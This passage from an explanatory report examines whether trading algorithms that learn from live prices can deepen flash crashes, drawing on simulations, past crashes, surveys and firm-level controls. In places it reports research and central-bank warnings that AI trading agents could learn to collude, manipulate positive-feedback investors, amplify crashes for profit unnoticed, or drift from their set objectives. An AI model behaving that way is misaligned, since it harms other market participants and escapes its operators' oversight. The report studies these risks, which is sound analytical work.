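The loop grows as long as each round's fall is larger than the last. The table shows how the outcome of the same initial $0.50 fall changes with the number of programs and with who else is trading.

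| Who is in the market | Further falls, round by round | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 programs | $0.28, $0.07 | $0.85 |
| 10 programs | $0.57, $0.59, $0.51, $0.31, $0.09 | $2.57 |
| 20 programs | $1.14, $4.25, $18.56 and still growing | over $24 after three rounds |
| 20 programs, plus buyers with a fixed baseline | $0.54, $0.47, $0.29, $0.08 | $1.88 |
| 20 programs with a learning rate of 0.0025 | $0.30, $0.09 | $0.89 |

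With ten programs, the loop stops because the volatility estimate comes to exceed the size of the price falls. A price change raises the estimate only if it is larger than the current standard deviation. By the last round, the estimate is 0.148 and the price falls by 0.09, so the estimate starts to decline and the programs start buying back shares. With twenty programs, the falls grow faster than the estimate, and the order book gets thinner with each fall.

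The buyers in the fourth row have a fixed baseline of 100 and buy 2,000 shares for each further dollar the price falls. Their demand doesn't shrink when volatility rises, so they can turn a collapse into a fall of less than two dollars. Slower volatility estimates instead reduce how much the programs sell.

Buyers who update their price baseline quickly do much less to support a falling price. They bet on a return to normal, but their baseline follows the price down, so they soon sell most of what they bought. Buyers with a fixed baseline keep supporting the price, but they need enough money to survive if the fall turns out to be real.

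These figures exaggerate the danger in some ways because the programs are identical and react at the same moment, and no new buyers arrive as the share gets cheaper. Real firms use different settings and holding periods, which spreads out their selling.

### Traders with a view of value

A much more detailed simulation supports the idea that fundamental traders, who have their own view of value, can limit a crash. *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024) models the market for E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 share index, using a full order book and time steps of 100 milliseconds. To imitate the crash of 6 May 2010, the simulation includes a large seller that trades a set percentage of the market's volume. The more often the fundamental traders traded, the smaller the simulated crash was.

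The size of the crash also depended on how much inventory market makers could hold and on the seller's share of volume, but increasing either one did not consistently make the crash larger or smaller. The researchers also studied mini flash crashes, which are smaller and faster. To set off more of them, they added a type of trader that causes sudden price shocks. The market makers' inventory limit affected how often the mini crashes happened and how deep they were. The trading frequency of fundamental traders made no obvious difference, perhaps because the mini crashes were over before those traders could act.

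All the traders in this model follow fixed rules, so none of them learns during the crash. The researchers used machine learning only beforehand, to fit the model to real market data. A crash can therefore reinforce itself without any learning algorithm.

### Volatility does not show who is amplifying a fall

A program that measures only volatility can't tell whether other traders are making a fall worse or resisting it. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves this for a simple model of a cryptocurrency exchange where a formula sets the price. Some traders are herd-followers, who buy after a rise and sell after a fall. Others do the opposite. The return in each period is

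return = β × direction of the last return + news

where the direction is +1 or −1. The feedback β (beta) is positive if herd-followers dominate and negative if their opponents do.

Suppose β is as large as the standard deviation of the news, and the news follows a bell curve. After a fall, the herd pushes the price down, and only unusually good news can outweigh that push, so the price falls again 84% of the time. A run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average. If the opponents are equally strong instead, the price falls again only 16% of the time, and a run lasts 1.2 periods on average.

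The two markets nevertheless have the same volatility, trading volume and frequency of large losses. In both, traders push the price up in half of all periods and down in the other half. The markets differ only in the order of these pushes. A program that sizes its position by volatility would on average hold the same position in both markets, although falls last five times as long in one of them.

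The order of returns does reveal the difference. Aldridge's test counts how often two successive returns have the same direction. If β is half the standard deviation of the news, about 108 observations are enough to identify the dominant group with at most a 5% chance of error. With one observation a second, that takes less than two minutes. But the calculation assumes constant feedback, and the feedback may change in a crash as traders leave.

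Herd-followers in this model always trade the same amount, however far the price has moved. Their selling makes falls last longer, but it doesn't make each fall larger than the last. That can happen when programs also respond to volatility.

### Herd-followers in cryptocurrency data

Measuring each strategy's own losses can also make herding look less harmful than it is. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of trader with reinforcement learning on hourly prices of the cryptocurrencies AAVE, ETC and SUI from March 2024 to February 2026. A "rational" trader was rewarded for returns but penalised for volatility and frequent trading. A "manipulator" earned a bonus for frequent trading, and a herd-follower earned a bonus for holding more after prices rose and less after they fell.

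An hour counted as stressed if a strategy lost more than 2%. Herd-followers had the most frequent stress episodes, but also the shortest. Manipulators had the fewest and the longest, although the rational traders' returns were the most volatile.

Aldridge explains in a separate theoretical paper why the herd-followers' episodes were short. The traders could be fully invested, half invested or out of the market, and could move only one step at a time. A herd-follower that sells after each fall is out of the market after two steps, so its own losses soon stop. In a real market, its selling would have pushed the price down for everyone who still held the asset.

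The experiment couldn't show that effect on the market, because the researchers trained each trader separately and its trades did not move the price. The traders also finished learning before the evaluation, so they didn't revise their strategies during a crash. They could still react to recent prices, since their inputs included volatility over the past 24 hours.

The results are preliminary. The paper describes them in one place as averages over five training runs and in another as based on a single run per setup and judged partly by eye. Two of the rational traders learned to hold nothing, which the researchers treat as a training failure.

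The hourly price data show little sign of herding. Aldridge and colleagues found that one hour's return barely predicted the next hour's. Hours with large falls did cluster together, which they attribute to changes in volatility. Hourly data can't rule out a feedback loop that starts and ends within minutes.

### Learners may join the herd

In Aldridge's model, learning algorithms learn to trade with a herd rather than calm the market by buying what the herd sells too cheaply. She added profit-seeking traders who could trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out, and who closed each position one period later. Trading against the herd always lost money on average, because the herd was likely to push the price further before the position closed.

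Trading with the herd became more profitable as more traders did it, because their combined trades made each price move more likely to continue. In one example, the trade carried a fee of 0.200. Before the fee, it earned 0.185 if none of the profit-seekers joined the herd and 0.216 if they all did. A profit-seeker would therefore lose money by joining alone but make money by staying in once all the others had joined.

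The outcome therefore depended on the share of learners that initially traded with the herd. A starting share of 15% shrank to 0.9%, while one of 40% grew to 98%. In the second case, the average run of falls lasted 3.6 periods, up from 2.6 with the herd alone.

This result seems to conflict with the damping role of buyers with a fixed baseline, but prices in Aldridge's model have no true value to return to, and traders must close their positions after one period. She notes that traders who compare the price with one on another market could resist the herd. A trader who has a reliable outside price and can wait may therefore profit from buying during a false fall, while one who learns only from the falling price may not.

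The traders in her simulation also learned much more slowly than a crash unfolds. They updated their strategies 400 times, each time after a new simulated market had run for 20,000 periods, so they did not learn during a fall in prices.

More sophisticated algorithms might also exploit the herd together. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) presents research by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. In Aldridge's model, traders can make a herd worse without coordinating, because each learns from its own profits.

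### Market makers can leave together

In Aldridge's model, market makers can resist a herd because they earn a spread for taking the other side of its trades. When only the herd and the market makers are trading, the market makers' trades shorten the average run of price falls from 2.6 periods to 2.0. They mainly stop new trends from forming and have little effect on a trend that has already started.

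Market makers stay only while the spread covers what they lose when the price keeps moving against them. As more money follows the herd, those losses rise, and in the model they all leave at the same point. Each one that leaves also makes market making less profitable for the rest, because trends then last longer.

Afterwards, market makers are slow to return. In an example where the herd trades 0.3 units per period, market makers leave once the profit-seekers who have joined the herd trade more than 0.51 units. They come back only when that amount falls below 0.21. Between those two points, the market can have plenty of market makers or none, depending on its recent history.

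Aldridge's model also suggests that fees can help, but only if they vary by type of trader. A high enough fee on every trade can drive out the profit-seekers who follow the herd, but it never makes trading against the herd worthwhile. Paying market makers does make it worthwhile, and lets them stay in the market when more money is following the trend.

This model is compatible with the AFM's argument that better predictions could keep market makers active in volatile periods. A market maker that predicts the next move better should lose less to the trend, so it could stay longer. But it would still leave once its expected losses exceeded the spread, and if its competitors used similar predictions, they would probably leave at about the same time.

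### Would real algorithms act alike?

In the worked example, five identical programs were almost harmless, but twenty caused a collapse. The loop's danger in practice therefore depends heavily on how similar firms' algorithms are, and on whether they become more similar as they improve.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, expects trading algorithms to be less varied than human traders. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech he called an extended thought experiment, he argued that human traders differ partly because each can process only a limited amount of information. Neural networks that can use all the available data may lose that variety. Once firms agree on the best design, they have little financial reason to use a different one. He admitted that this was an intuition. Algorithms trained on different data, with different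 settings and over different time horizons, could turn out to be as diverse as people.

Hall also said that learning during use helps an algorithm cope with a changed market but risks "adjusting too aggressively to new information". He gave the example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network completely overwrites what it learned before. An algorithm that has included false prices in its baseline has a simple version of the same problem.

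Hall also worried that algorithms might learn to make crashes worse on purpose. An algorithm rewarded only for profit could learn that it earns most in unstable markets and amplify any shock. Nobody would notice this tendency on an ordinary day. Hall pointed to the simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which trading programs learned to earn profits almost as high as a cartel's although nobody had told them to cooperate. The simulated market also became less liquid, and lower liquidity strengthens the volatility loop.

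Hall stressed in 2024 that he was describing possible future systems, not anything he saw in the market. Les Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech called "Principals and Agents". According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

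Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the algorithms are badly designed. They argue that any trader facing a shock must choose whether to sell or stay in the market. If the shock looks small, staying is more profitable, and buying after an excessive fall helps to stabilise the market. If it looks severe enough to bankrupt the trader, selling early is better because the first sellers get the best prices, and each sale gives others more reason to sell.

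They therefore expect AI to make markets calmer most of the time and crises more violent. A crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. If so, the AFM could be right about moderately volatile periods and Hall about severe ones.

Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that algorithms are most likely to be wrong when their decisions matter most. Severe crises are rare, each one is different, and traders don't reveal in advance how they would react, so algorithms have little useful data to learn from. False prices could make that problem worse. An algorithm that mistakes a broken data feed for the start of a crisis might sell, and its selling would give other algorithms real evidence of a fall.

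Their paper is an argument about incentives and doesn't measure how trading algorithms behave. It also covers much more than short-term trading, including banks that stop lending to one another. It gives good reason to expect correlated selling in a severe shock, but it can't show how large the shock would have to be.

### What central banks are testing

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the Bank's testing would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs (Insurance Journal, 2026). In her 30 June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives had drifted from those originally set. She added that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research,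 but that this could change quickly.

By November, the Bank of England's concern had grown. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual AI agents and the interactions between them. That statement is about AI agents in general, not a crash caused by trading algorithms. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee also examined what might happen when many agents at different institutions respond to similar information.

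One of the Bank's experiments is Project Logos, which it runs with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The project will have AI agents based on large language models manage investment portfolios in a simulated market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). It will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike.

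The BIS announced the project on 4 June 2026 without any results, and later that month Breeden described it as experimentation with simulation methods. The project's findings could help show whether agents built on the same language models tend to buy and sell together. They would be less useful for understanding how a baseline becomes inaccurate within minutes, because the project studies how agents divide money among investments, not how fast trading programs update their estimates.

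## Has a learning algorithm ever caused a flash crash?

No public investigation has concluded that an algorithm caused a flash crash by learning from live prices. Automated programs did much of the damage in the best-documented cases, but they were following fixed rules, running faulty code or carrying out a mistaken order. This record is only limited evidence that learning algorithms are safe, because trading firms keep their algorithms secret and investigators have rarely checked whether those algorithms were learning.

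Accounts of flash crashes often don't distinguish between automation, adaptation and learning. An automated program trades without a person approving each order. An adaptive program trades differently when the market changes, which it can do by following a fixed rule. A learning program also keeps an estimate or a set of weights and revises it as data arrive.

### 6 May 2010

American shares were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself in case the shares it owned fell. The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23.

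Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash. They released their joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) analysed the E-mini's trading records in *The Flash Crash*, and a later version quotes the regulators' account at length. The timeline below combines that account with figures from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and the SEC's May 2010 testimony.

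| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, and the exchange stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
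| 2:47 | The Dow Jones index is 9.16% below the previous day's close |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it was before the fall |

### A program that mistook volume for buyers

The fund company's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. Traders usually choose such a rule because they expect a large sale to do less harm when many others are trading.

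On the three previous days, about 5,900 E-minis changed hands in an average minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken more than two hours. Instead, it sold about 35,000 in the first thirteen minutes, about five times that rate. The regulators found that the same company had once taken more than five hours to make a sale of this size, using manual trading and several algorithms that also took price and time into account.

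Volume had stopped being a good measure of how many people wanted to buy. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, while buy orders in the book fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. Much of the trading at the worst moment was between high-frequency traders passing the same contracts to one another, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato.

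The program's own sales could also increase its later sales. Suppose that each contract it sold changed hands five times within a minute. A sale of 1,000 contracts would then create 5,000 contracts of volume, and the program would sell another 450 in response. If each contract changed hands more than eleven times, the program's selling would keep growing even if no other contracts changed hands. These numbers are illustrative, since the published figures don't show how often individual contracts changed hands.

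The program in effect had a baseline for volume that it replaced every minute, so one abnormal minute became the standard for the next. This is similar to absorption, but with volume instead of price. The program adapted to the market but did not learn from it, since it carried nothing forward from earlier minutes and its 9% rule was the same at 2:45 as at 2:32.

### The same strategy, only faster

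Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 of the 15,422 accounts that traded the E-mini that day as high-frequency traders. To see whether these accounts had changed their behaviour, they related each second's change in the accounts' combined inventory to price changes in that second and the previous twenty. They then tested whether this relation changed while prices were falling, and almost none of it did. The accounts' combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, so they would not have held a large part of a 75,000-contract sale.

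The researchers concluded that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but had not caused it. These traders often filled the last few buy orders at a given price just before the price fell, and they sold off their own holdings when few buyers were left. Slower market makers, who bought as prices fell, were overwhelmed. On the previous days they had taken about 175 seconds to halve their inventories, but on 6 May they took about 90.

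High-frequency traders did switch sooner from following a price move to trading against it on 6 May. Slides on the study, also called *The Flash Crash*, show that on the previous three days they traded in the direction of a move for about five seconds and against it after ten. On 6 May they traded with the move for two seconds and against it after four. The slides describe this as the same strategy carried out faster.

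A program with fixed rules would behave this way in a busy market if it measured time in trades or order-book changes, but a program that had learned new settings could have done the same. The records don't show which kind of program it was, because they list the account, time and price of each trade but not what the software was doing.

The market traded fast enough for an algorithm to learn the crash prices as normal. On the three days before the crash, the E-mini traded about 18 times a second. At that pace, a weighted mean with a learning rate of 0.01 per trade has a half-life of less than four seconds. It would have followed the price down throughout the thirteen-minute fall and treated the bottom as nearly normal. It is unknown whether any firm was using such a baseline for its trades.

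CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, replied to the regulators that the 75,000 contracts were genuine hedging and that its markets had functioned properly all day. The sale was about 1.5% of the 5.1 million contracts traded that day. But that total includes the hot-potato trading, so, as with the fund company's rule, a sale can be a small share of volume and still be too large for the remaining buyers.

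### Programs that stopped because prices looked wrong

The second part of the crash began as the futures were recovering. Many individual shares kept falling after 2:45 because the firms that usually bought them had stopped quoting.

CFTC and SEC staff interviewed these firms and found that many of their automated systems had paused when prices moved beyond preset limits. The pauses gave people time to decide what to do. The firms worried that the extreme prices might come from faulty data, that their losses or positions might exceed their limits, and that exchanges might later cancel some of their trades and leave them with unwanted positions. Some firms resumed trading with wider spreads or smaller orders, and others withdrew completely.

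Sell orders kept arriving, many from small investors who had left instructions to sell if a share fell to a certain price. With so few buyers left, some shares traded for a cent or less. A few trades took place at $100,000. These prices came largely from placeholder quotes, which market makers had posted only to meet their obligation to quote and never expected to trade on.

The paused programs treated the lower prices as suspect and stopped trading, which is almost the opposite of absorption. A program that had absorbed those prices might have kept buying near them. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many paused at once, they removed the orders that could have kept prices reasonable, and people ended up trading at prices that might have been false.

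The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as clearly erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, but an online learner would have updated its baseline on those trades before they were cancelled. If its baseline were $40 and its learning rate 0.01 per trade, ten trades at one cent would have lowered the baseline to about $36.20. The exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so a trade at half the normal price remained in the official record.

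### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because it installed software incorrectly. According to a 2013 SEC order against the firm, Knight had added new code to the system that sent its customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, and the switch still activated Power Peg on the server without the new code.

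Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once these added up to the full amount. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that kept count, so the function no longer stopped when an order was filled. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

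The automated system's problem was that it didn't adapt enough. It kept trading because it received no signal that its task was complete. It was not learning from prices, and the episode was not a flash crash in the usual sense, since some of the shares rose.

Knight's errors could still have misled algorithms at other firms. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. An algorithm learning from one of those stocks would have taken most of its data from a broken program. However, the SEC's findings are about Knight's own systems, so they don't show how other firms' algorithms responded.

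### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

European shares plunged on 2 May 2022 because a trader at Citigroup in London mistyped an order. According to British regulators, who fined the bank almost £62 million in 2024, the trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created an order worth $444 billion.

The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader was able to dismiss it without reading the rest. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm designed to spread the sale over the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

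The algorithm was carrying out an instruction that was thousands of times too large, and the regulators blamed the bank's controls. An algorithm of this kind may adapt the pace of its sales to the market, but its estimates didn't cause the problem. A learning algorithm given the same instruction could have done just as much harm.

### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 looks more like a case of a false baseline. Prices fell sharply after President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Trading platforms automatically closed more than $19 billion of positions opened with borrowed money.

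On Binance, the largest platform, traders could use USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, as collateral for such positions. During the crash, USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued the collateral largely by the prices in its own order book.

Suppose a trader had put up 100,000 USDe against a debt of $80,000. The collateral would have been worth nearly $100,000 on other venues but only $65,000 by Binance's measure. The system would have sold it, even though the trader could still cover the debt. Such forced sales could push the price on Binance down further and make the next trader's collateral look inadequate.

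Binance paid about $283 million to compensate customers who had used USDe or two similarly affected tokens as collateral. It argued that the false valuations could not have caused the main fall, because the wider market had reached its low about 15 minutes before these tokens lost their normal value. Binance has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it. The false valuations could still have increased customers' losses afterwards.

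The valuation rule adapted immediately to the latest price, but by following a formula rather than by learning. The case shows that even a system that does not learn can act on a false standard if it takes that standard from one distorted market. Comparing the price with those on other platforms would have exposed the error.

### No new case in the 2026 reports

The main 2026 publications on AI and market stability don't add a case in which live learning went wrong. FMSB, an industry body, attributed past flash crashes to technology failures and wrote that these were "not a result of AI". This is a general judgement, because FMSB did not examine individual crashes.

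The AFM came closer to blaming trading models when it described the market's reaction to the false tariff report of April 2025 as a feedback loop, in which models reacted to the same rumour in similar ways. But it did not identify any of the models or show that they were learning, and people could have traded on the rumour too.

The Bank of England wrote in November 2026 that weaknesses it had already identified had amplified some recent market moves. In one example from its summary, hedge funds helped push up French government bond yields by cutting positions they had financed with borrowing. That mechanism is different from an algorithm learning false prices within minutes.

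The closest documented failure of a self-updating algorithm in live trading is Timber Hill's market maker in Norway. It probably followed a fixed rule, and it did not cause a crash.

### How many algorithms learn while they trade?

No regulator or industry body has published a count of trading algorithms that learn from live data. The available surveys instead measure how many firms use machine learning or how much freedom they give it.

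Machine learning itself is common. At the high-frequency firms that the AFM surveyed in 2022, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for trading shares and futures included a machine-learning component. The firms' models often had hundreds or thousands of inputs. The sample was small, and the AFM warned that it did not represent all high-frequency trading.

The firms regularly updated the weights in these models, which could change how the algorithms behaved. The AFM's 2023 findings don't show whether this meant, for example, installing a new version every week or adjusting the weights after every trade. In its 2026 study, the AFM described the earlier research as showing a shift to "adaptive systems that learn in real-time". The 2023 findings are better evidence that the systems were adaptive than that they learned in real time.

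Survey answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. AFM noted that a firm might say it did not use machine learning in trading, but answer yes when asked whether a machine-learning model set any of the prices or volatility estimates its trading algorithm used. A question about live learning could cause the same confusion, since a model with frozen weights may still rely on running statistics.

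Fully autonomous trading appears to be rare. FMSB found that AI models in trading usually supplied forecasts or other inputs to larger systems, which people could supervise and stop. It did not find generative AI making trades directly. AFM wrote in 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread, although firms might use self-learning algorithms to predict prices or improve order execution.

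An algorithm can learn without being autonomous. A trader may watch it all day and be able to stop it at any time while it revises its estimates twenty times a second. The trader sees its orders and profits but doesn't approve each revision. A program could also trade unsupervised without learning, using weights that nobody had changed for a year.

A hypothetical example in the FMSB's review suggests that live updating is not unusual. In it, a currency dealer whose models update from live data also uses reinforcement learning to improve execution and adjust the prices it offers clients. The FMSB recommends handling the live-updated models like "any other model updating in real-time", which implies that its members already know such models. But elsewhere the review says that more autonomous and adaptive systems are not yet in use in market-facing roles.

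Lambert (2026), in *AI in Markets*, reports that the head of a quantitative trading group at Bank of America chaired the review's working group. Practitioners like him can see systems that academics can't, but they also benefit if regulators accept one of the review's conclusions, that existing controls are good enough.

Broader surveys give even less information about live learning. In a survey of 118 financial firms published by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in 2024, three-quarters were using AI. Firms reported that 55% of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% made decisions fully autonomously. Those figures cover trading along with insurance, lending, customer service and many other uses.

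AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) reports that 53% of 323 surveyed firms used AI or planned to within a year. Among proprietary traders, who trade with their own money, the share was 72%. That figure would include firms that use AI only to summarise research as well as firms whose algorithms learn from every trade.

Longer-term investors appear to use AI mainly for such research. Lim, Singh and Stobo (2025) found in *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* that asset managers who had adopted AI used it mostly to analyse data and generate ideas, and less to make or execute trades automatically. This lowers the general risk somewhat, but a flash crash depends on the much smaller group of firms that trade within seconds.

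Simple live updating, such as a running estimate of volatility, is probably widespread, since market makers could hardly quote prices without it. Fewer programs probably update the weights of large neural networks live, and fewer still probably continue reinforcement learning while they trade. Even the simplest of these methods can incorporate false prices, so the rarity of advanced AI in live trading is only partly reassuring.

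### Why the lack of a known case proves little

The value of a clean record depends on how likely investigators were to find a case if there was one. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that live learning made at least one past flash crash worse. Let d be the probability that investigators would have discovered and published this if it had happened. If they report nothing, the probability becomes

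p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 20%. If investigators would have found a case nine times out of ten, the fact that they found none lowers the probability to about 2%. If they would have found it only one time in ten, the probability is still about 18%.

The value of d has probably been low, because exchanges record orders and trades, but the estimates that produced them stay on the firm's own computers. Even the trading records are hard to obtain. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the CFTC had shut off academic access to the relevant data after the team published its first results, and that other researchers would probably never be able to check the findings.

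The regulators' 2010 report also failed to mention an important participant, the London trader Navinder Sarao, although his orders were in the exchange's records. In 2015, American authorities charged him with using an automated program to place deceptive orders in E-minis, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, though how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. An algorithm's internal estimate would have been harder for investigators to find than his orders.

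An online learner also overwrites the evidence of what it had learned. At the E-mini's normal pace, a baseline with a learning rate of 0.01 would have lost practically all trace of the crash within a few minutes of the recovery. A firm could reconstruct the earlier baseline by rerunning the algorithm on the market data, but it would need the same version of the software and the data in the order its own computers received it. In 2026, the AFM proposed that firms keep minimum records of model versions, retraining and human interventions, which suggests that supervisors can't yet count on having them.

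Some firms may not know why their own algorithms traded. Most firms in the AFM's 2022 research were not very worried about being unable to explain their models, because they thought monitoring the resulting orders was enough. The AFM disagreed, and expected a firm to be able to explain an algorithm's behaviour if it seemed to have caused disorderly trading. When a model has a thousand inputs, many of them combinations of others, it can be hard to tell that one distorted input was responsible.

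Publicly known failures are also a biased sample. The detailed accounts of Knight and Citigroup exist because regulators penalised those firms for inadequate controls. A learning algorithm could make a fall worse while working as designed and within all its limits. If a large sale or a false news report started the fall, investigators would probably name that as the cause and might never examine how other programs had updated their estimates.

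The record is still some evidence that no learning algorithm has caused a very large crash by itself. Investigators with legal powers traced Knight's loss to a single server, so they would have a good chance of identifying such an algorithm. They have also explained the main events without referring to learning. It would be harder to detect a case in which several firms' algorithms each learned a slightly wrong price and together deepened a fall that something else had started.

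In April 2026, the AFM announced that it would ask a number of investment firms and banks in the third quarter for the reports of their yearly checks on trading algorithms, with a particular focus on AI and machine learning. Those reports could show the supervisor which algorithms learn while they trade, but firms do not submit them to the public.

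## What can a firm do to keep its algorithm from learning false prices?

A firm can check prices before its algorithm learns from them, and it can stop the learning or restore an earlier state when something looks wrong. If that fails, a kill switch and limits that the algorithm can't change restrict the damage. Each control can be triggered by mistake when a price change is real, and a firm that protects itself by withdrawing from the market leaves other traders with fewer orders to trade against.

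The main European rules for firms that trade by algorithm are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6. They require limits and a kill switch, but don't mention freezing or restoring what an algorithm has learned. The figures for freezing and restoring are illustrative and use the earlier example of a share that falls from 100 to 90 for three minutes, with one print a second and a learning rate of 0.01.

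### Checking prices before learning from them

A data check can reject a reported trade that has an old timestamp, follows a gap in the feed's numbering, or doesn't appear on a second feed from the same exchange. This catches errors that arise between the exchange and the firm, but not genuine trades at absurd prices, because those appear on every feed.

The check can reject real prices in a fast market. Suppose one feed arrives half a second later than the other, and the program rejects any print on which they differ by more than 0.05. If the share really falls from 100 to 90 over a minute, the feeds differ by about 0.08 throughout the fall, and the program rejects every print.

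Checking prices also takes time, which hurts a program that competes on speed. A firm can limit this harm by having the program trade on new prices immediately but learn from them 30 seconds later. If the prices fail a check in that time, the firm discards them before they affect the program's baseline. But the baseline is then always 30 seconds behind the market.

RTS 6 requires firms to test whether an algorithm adequately processes the data it receives from the exchange. Their emergency plans must also cover the loss or alteration of critical data.

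### Freezing the learning

A firm can build a gate into the model to reject single prints that are too far from the baseline. It can also add a freeze that stops all updates, including those to volatility, the relation between instruments and any weights. A signal other than the price can trigger the freeze, such as a disagreement between feeds or an unusually wide spread. The trigger needs a fixed threshold, because an alarm based on the program's own standard deviation stops going off by the twelfth false print.

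The freeze preserves whatever the program has learned by the time it starts, so a delay of a few seconds matters.

| Delay before the freeze | Baseline and standard deviation at 1 print a second | At 20 prints a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 and 0.10 | 100.00 and 0.10 |
| 1 second | 99.90 and 1.00 | 98.18 and 3.86 |
| 5 seconds | 99.51 and 2.16 | 93.66 and 4.82 |
| 30 seconds | 97.40 and 4.39 | 90.02 and 0.49 |

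Under RTS 6, a firm's monitoring system has up to five seconds to alert staff to a problem. At 20 prints a second, the baseline will have moved almost two-thirds of the way to the false price by then. A useful freeze therefore has to be automatic and take effect before the baseline updates.

If the fall is real, a frozen program keeps treating 100 as normal. The strategy that bets on a return to normal would buy 1,000 shares at 90 and hold them however far the price fell. A frozen volatility estimate can also make positions too risky. If the true standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.50, a position sized to gain or lose $100 on a typical move now gains or loses $500. A firm that freezes learning should therefore also restrict trading, for example by allowing only trades that reduce the program's position.

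Competitors can also exploit a freeze. In a thinly traded share, someone could make one odd trade to trigger it and then trade against a program that has stopped adapting.

### Going back to an earlier state

If the freeze comes too late, the firm can restore a saved copy of everything the program had learned before the false prices. In the example, this immediately corrects the baseline, which would otherwise take more than seven minutes to recover, and the standard deviation, which would take even longer.

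The saved copy has to predate the false prices. A program that saves its state every minute and keeps only the latest copy would restore a baseline of 92.99 or lower after the three-minute episode. Keeping more copies of a small model takes little storage. At one megabyte each, a copy every second for a six-and-a-half-hour trading day takes about 23 gigabytes. Slow poisoning is harder to undo because the firm may not know when it began.

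Restoring the baseline doesn't undo trades the program has already made. If the firm restores it just before the program reacts to the first print back at 100, the program sells its remaining 164 shares and ends with no position. If the firm is a moment late, the program will already be 836 shares short and will buy back all 836 at once. In the thin market described earlier, where every 100 shares move the price by $0.50, that purchase would raise the price by about $4.

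A rollback also erases anything true that the program learned in the meantime. On the day the franc jumped, restoring an old copy would have brought back 1.20 francs per euro as the normal price. The firm can avoid this by restoring the old copy and then replaying the later prints to it, leaving out those the firm has identified as false. That requires a complete record of the data in the order the program received them. RTS 6 already requires something similar of European firms, whose systems for detecting market manipulation must be able to replay orders and transactions.

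### Limits the algorithm can't change

Hard limits restrict what a program can do with a false price, but they don't prevent it from learning one. The market maker that values a fund at 91.64 when it is worth 100 can lose at most $4,180 by selling too cheaply if the firm caps its position at 500 shares. A price collar of 5% around an independent value of 100 would block those sales.

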